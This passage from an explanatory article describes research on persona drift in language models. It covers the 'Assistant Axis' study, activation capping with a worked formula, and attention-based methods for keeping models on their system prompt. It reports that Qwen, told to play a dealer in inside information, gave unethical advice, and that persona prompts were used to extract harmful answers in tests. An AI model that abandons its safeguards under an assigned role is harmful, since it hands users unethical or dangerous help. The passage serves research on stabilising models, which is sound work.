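To find the Assistant Axis, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. A judge model picked out the replies that played the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over those replies for each role. They also averaged its activations over replies given in its normal manner. The axis is this normal average minus the mean of the role averages.

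Pushing the activations along this line changes behaviour as expected. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

They then measured where models sat on the axis during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations of each type. Models stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing. They moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems as if in therapy, or discussed whether AI is conscious. The latest user message predicted a model's position fairly well (it explained 53% to 77% of the variation) but was little help in predicting how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In these tests, then, a model's position depended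 more on the current subject than on its earlier position.

Customers of a bicycle shop mostly ask for practical instructions, which are among the messages that keep a model close to its default assistant persona. That suits the "calm and plain-spoken" assistant but could hurt the gruff mechanic, because practical questions can pull a model out of an assigned role. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a dealer in inside information, and it gave unethical advice until a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back towards the assistant persona. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The shift was welcome there, but it would be a failure if a few practical questions made the gruff mechanic polite.

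Lu and colleagues' stabilizing method, activation capping, steps in only when a model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation at one layer of the model, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed on it. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and h is at 3 along the axis, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves h to 5. If h is already at 5 or above, the formula changes nothing. The best settings applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

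Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results could be a little worse on new prompts. None of the models was a leading commercial one, and none reasoned before replying.

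Capping made models safer but wasn't designed to make them obey a system prompt. It might prevent some odd replies in emotional conversations when the assistant's persona is already close to the default. With a gruff mechanic, it would push the model away from the persona, so a developer would need a different axis. Lu and colleagues built on earlier work that found directions for individual character traits, so a "gruff" direction is conceivable, but the developer would have to check that steering along it didn't also make the mechanic's advice worse.

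### Keeping attention on the prompt

If drift comes partly from fading attention to the system prompt, a direct remedy is to increase that attention, which reduced drift in 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues. But the extra attention has to come from the rest of the conversation. Suppose a prompt receives 1% of a head's attention and software raises that to 10%. Each prompt token then gets ten times as much attention, while every other token, including those in the customer's question, gets about 9% less. Too large an increase will therefore make the assistant misread the question even as it keeps to its persona.

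SyRuP's reward network avoids this competition. It holds the system prompt in a separate memory and attends only to that memory, so all of its attention stays on the prompt however long the conversation grows. This may help explain the large gain on multi-turn conflicts, although the amplified difference between the two prompts probably also contributed. When Kim and colleagues compared this design with simpler reward networks, the choice of network mattered more when they used the reward alone than when they added the amplification.

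The direct evidence that changing a model's attention helps it follow the prompt comes from models several generations old, so it may not apply to current ones. A company that rents access to a model can't change the model's attention directly, but repeating the system prompt may have a similar effect because it gives the model more system prompt tokens to attend to.
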